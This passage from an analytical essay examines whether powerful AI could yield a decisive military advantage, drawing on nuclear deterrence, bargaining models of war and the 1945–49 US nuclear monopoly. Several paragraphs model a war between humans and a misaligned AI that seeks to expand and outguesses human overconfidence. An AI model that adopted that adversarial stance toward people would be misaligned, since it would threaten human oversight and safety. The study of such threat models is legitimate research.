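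- **Missile defence.** An interceptor system has less than 30 minutes to deal with warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of roughly $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Near-certainty is so hard to reach because the attacker must destroy everything at once. Suppose a rival has 100 mobile launchers and each attack on a launcher works 99% of the time, independently of the others. The attacker would have only a 37% chance of destroying all 100. To raise that to 99%, each attack would have to work 99.99% of the time. However, the successes might not be independent. One breakthrough in sensing could expose every launcher together, and the attacker's chance would then be much higher than in this calculation.

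An attacker would also struggle to estimate its chance of success. It couldn't rehearse against the real submarines, and testing malware on a rival's nuclear network might look like the start of an attack, so it would have to rely on simulations of systems the rival keeps secret. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The 2% in the earlier example represents this doubt, which would remain even if the system was right.

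Patell and Guest use Coates's definition of decisive strategic advantage and attribute a similar view to a forthcoming manuscript by Coates. They say Coates concludes that being the only actor with powerful AI would probably not give that actor such an advantage, because too many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at the same time.

### How much depends on speed

Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly assume that the defender has time to respond, though Lalwani accepts that very fast AI progress could change the calculation. Defenders have been temporarily vulnerable before. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, but Winter-Levy says this advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike.

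Nuclear forces change slowly. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. In a thought experiment from OpenAI, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. Before the last of the twelve submarines first deployed, the science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

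The thought experiment shows how a whole fleet could become obsolete before it was complete, but the factor of ten is an assumption, and faster research would also help the people who hide submarines. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* says that if AI greatly accelerated science, a defender with such slow procurement might be unable to stay ahead, but that constant innovation could probably always preserve some way of inflicting unacceptable damage on an aggressor.

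A rival close behind the leader would not have to rely on old equipment. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over a country with today's AI but none over a country whose systems are only slightly behind. A large gap may be hard to maintain, because states can steal the leader's models at current levels of cybersecurity, and a country that feared being left behind might turn to sabotage. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that militaries adapt to each other, which limits how easily even a perfect intelligence could win strategic victories.

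Fearon also objects to how people argue for a decisive advantage. He says that if they can assume AI will have any capability that physics allows, there are endless threats and no defence against any of them, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. This is a good reason not to base policy on unlimited speculation, but it doesn't show that the capabilities are impossible. Most of these technical arguments concern forces that exist now or that states already plan, while rivals for the accessible universe might face each other after many decades of technical progress. The arguments are therefore much stronger evidence about the next twenty years than about that contest.

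### Winning and winning unharmed

Nuclear retaliation can make victory terrible without making it unlikely. Katzke and Futerman note that the United States might ultimately win an all-out war with China, but is unwilling to risk losing a major city to do so.

In Fearon's version of the model, each side bears its own costs, so the weaker side could get a larger share if the stronger side wants to avoid the damage of war. If a leader has a 99% chance of winning but considers losing its cities as bad as losing 30% of the universe, it would accept any share above 69%, so it might concede nearly a third. A leader that cared only about galaxies would still hold out for nearly 99%.

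In a contest between humans and a misaligned AI, the AI might have no population to protect, so the nuclear arguments give humans a strong claim only while their weapons could destroy the computers and factories the AI needs to expand.

### Why rivals would misjudge the odds

Even if a decisive advantage were possible, linear rivals could reach a deal only if their estimates of the odds almost matched, as the condition for disagreement showed.

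AI makes strength unusually hard to judge. States can count planes and missiles, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes AI as hard to count and its capabilities as often mismeasured. Governments are therefore likely to disagree about the balance of power. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, is somewhat more hopeful, because governments can already estimate roughly how much computing power others have. But he notes that a country may run its datacentres abroad, that outsiders can't easily tell what a given chip is doing, and that better algorithms get more from the same hardware.

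Goldstein gives several reasons to expect even worse estimates in a conflict between humans and AI systems.

1. Developers measure AI systems with tests such as multiple-choice questions, and nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of winning a war.
2. Much of the fighting might be over information or control of the internet, for which there is little military experience.
3. Weapons that work on people may do nothing to machines, and AI systems will have an unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses.
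4. There has never been a war between humans and AI, whereas human enemies often have a long record of fighting each other.
5. Nobody can read an AI system's plans from its internal workings, and AI systems often behave in surprising ways outside the conditions of their training.
6. AI systems may make decisions within nanoseconds, and it is hard to predict how this would affect a war.

These reasons show that the odds would be uncertain, but not that the two sides would disagree about them. Two equally ignorant rivals might settle on the same estimate, and a deal would then be as easy as if they had known the truth. Goldstein recognises this and adds three reasons to expect disagreement. Humans and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently. Each side has a reason to bluff, and bluffing works better when strength is hard to measure. Many people may also assume that AI systems will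 always be docile, and would therefore treat their own victory as certain.

That last error would prevent almost any deal. Suppose an AI correctly put its chance of winning at 99% and humans put it at zero. If both sides had linear values, no division would satisfy both unless the war would destroy almost half of everything. Humans are more likely to be this overconfident while AI systems still seem weak. Experience of more capable systems might correct the error, but the necessary evidence might come only from an attack.

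The contributors to the collection disagree about when misjudgement is most dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals' AI can do. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would give everyone a shared understanding of the risks. Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. In the model, Kreps's concern is a gap between the two estimates of the odds, which openness would narrow. But a fast race could also shift the true odds a long way before a deal was ready, and then agreement about the odds would not prevent a preventive war.

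Mistaken beliefs can start a war even if a decisive advantage is impossible. Karl Mueller, a defence analyst whose chapter follows Fearon's, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. A state might attack because it feared its rival would soon be able to disarm it, even if the rival could never gain that ability. Fearon's technical argument would prevent this only if the government found it convincing.

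### Strong states and weaker rivals

The rivalry between the United States and Russia suggests that a weaker state can keep much more than its chance of winning a war would justify. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far stronger. The United States still has limited leverage on the matters Russia cares about most, because Russia can threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war. He describes such contests as a "balance of nerves", where the result depends more on which side cares more and will run the greater risk than on which side is stronger. The example applies only when the weaker side can still do terrible damage, and a leader with a strategic monopoly would have prevented that.

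Goldstein mentions the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, as a case in which an attacker greatly overestimated its chances, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a possible second case. American forces quickly defeated the Iraqi army but then faced years of insurgency, so even an accurate forecast of the battles would have been a poor forecast of control over the country. The winner of a war for the universe would need to keep control indefinitely, which is less likely than winning the first battle. An AI-run surveillance state might make lasting control about as likely as the initial victory, since Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that such a regime would be unshakable.

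### The American nuclear monopoly

No state has come closer to the leader's position than the United States did between July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, and August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Some people argued for using the advantage while it lasted. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise.

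The atomic bomb did not make an American victory certain, even while the United States was the only country that had it. The United States had only a handful of bombs in the first years, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. In May 1949, an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but concluded that this alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender.

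Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that the United States refrained from using its nuclear monopoly to conquer the world for ethical, political and normative reasons, according to the summary of the podcast *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*. These motives are hard to separate from military limits, because a government that expects a long and terrible war also has practical reasons for restraint. The history therefore can't settle how the same government would have behaved if it could have disarmed the Soviet Union at almost no risk.

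The United States also offered a deal, the Baruch Plan, which the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. It proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic activities, inspect every country, and punish violators. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. The Soviet Union rejected these terms and proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first.

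The two governments disagreed about who would have to trust the other first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened itself to inspectors and given up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have lost its advantage before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building bombs in secret. This commitment problem was enough to prevent an agreement, even though the United States was offering to give up its monopoly.

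The Soviet Union also had little reason to accept terms that reflected its weakness in 1946, since it was already working on a bomb. In July 1949, the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. This four-year error about a huge industrial programme is a reason to doubt that any leader could know its lead to within a percentage point. But waiting made sense for the Soviet Union because its disadvantage was temporary, and it would not help a side whose disadvantage was permanent.
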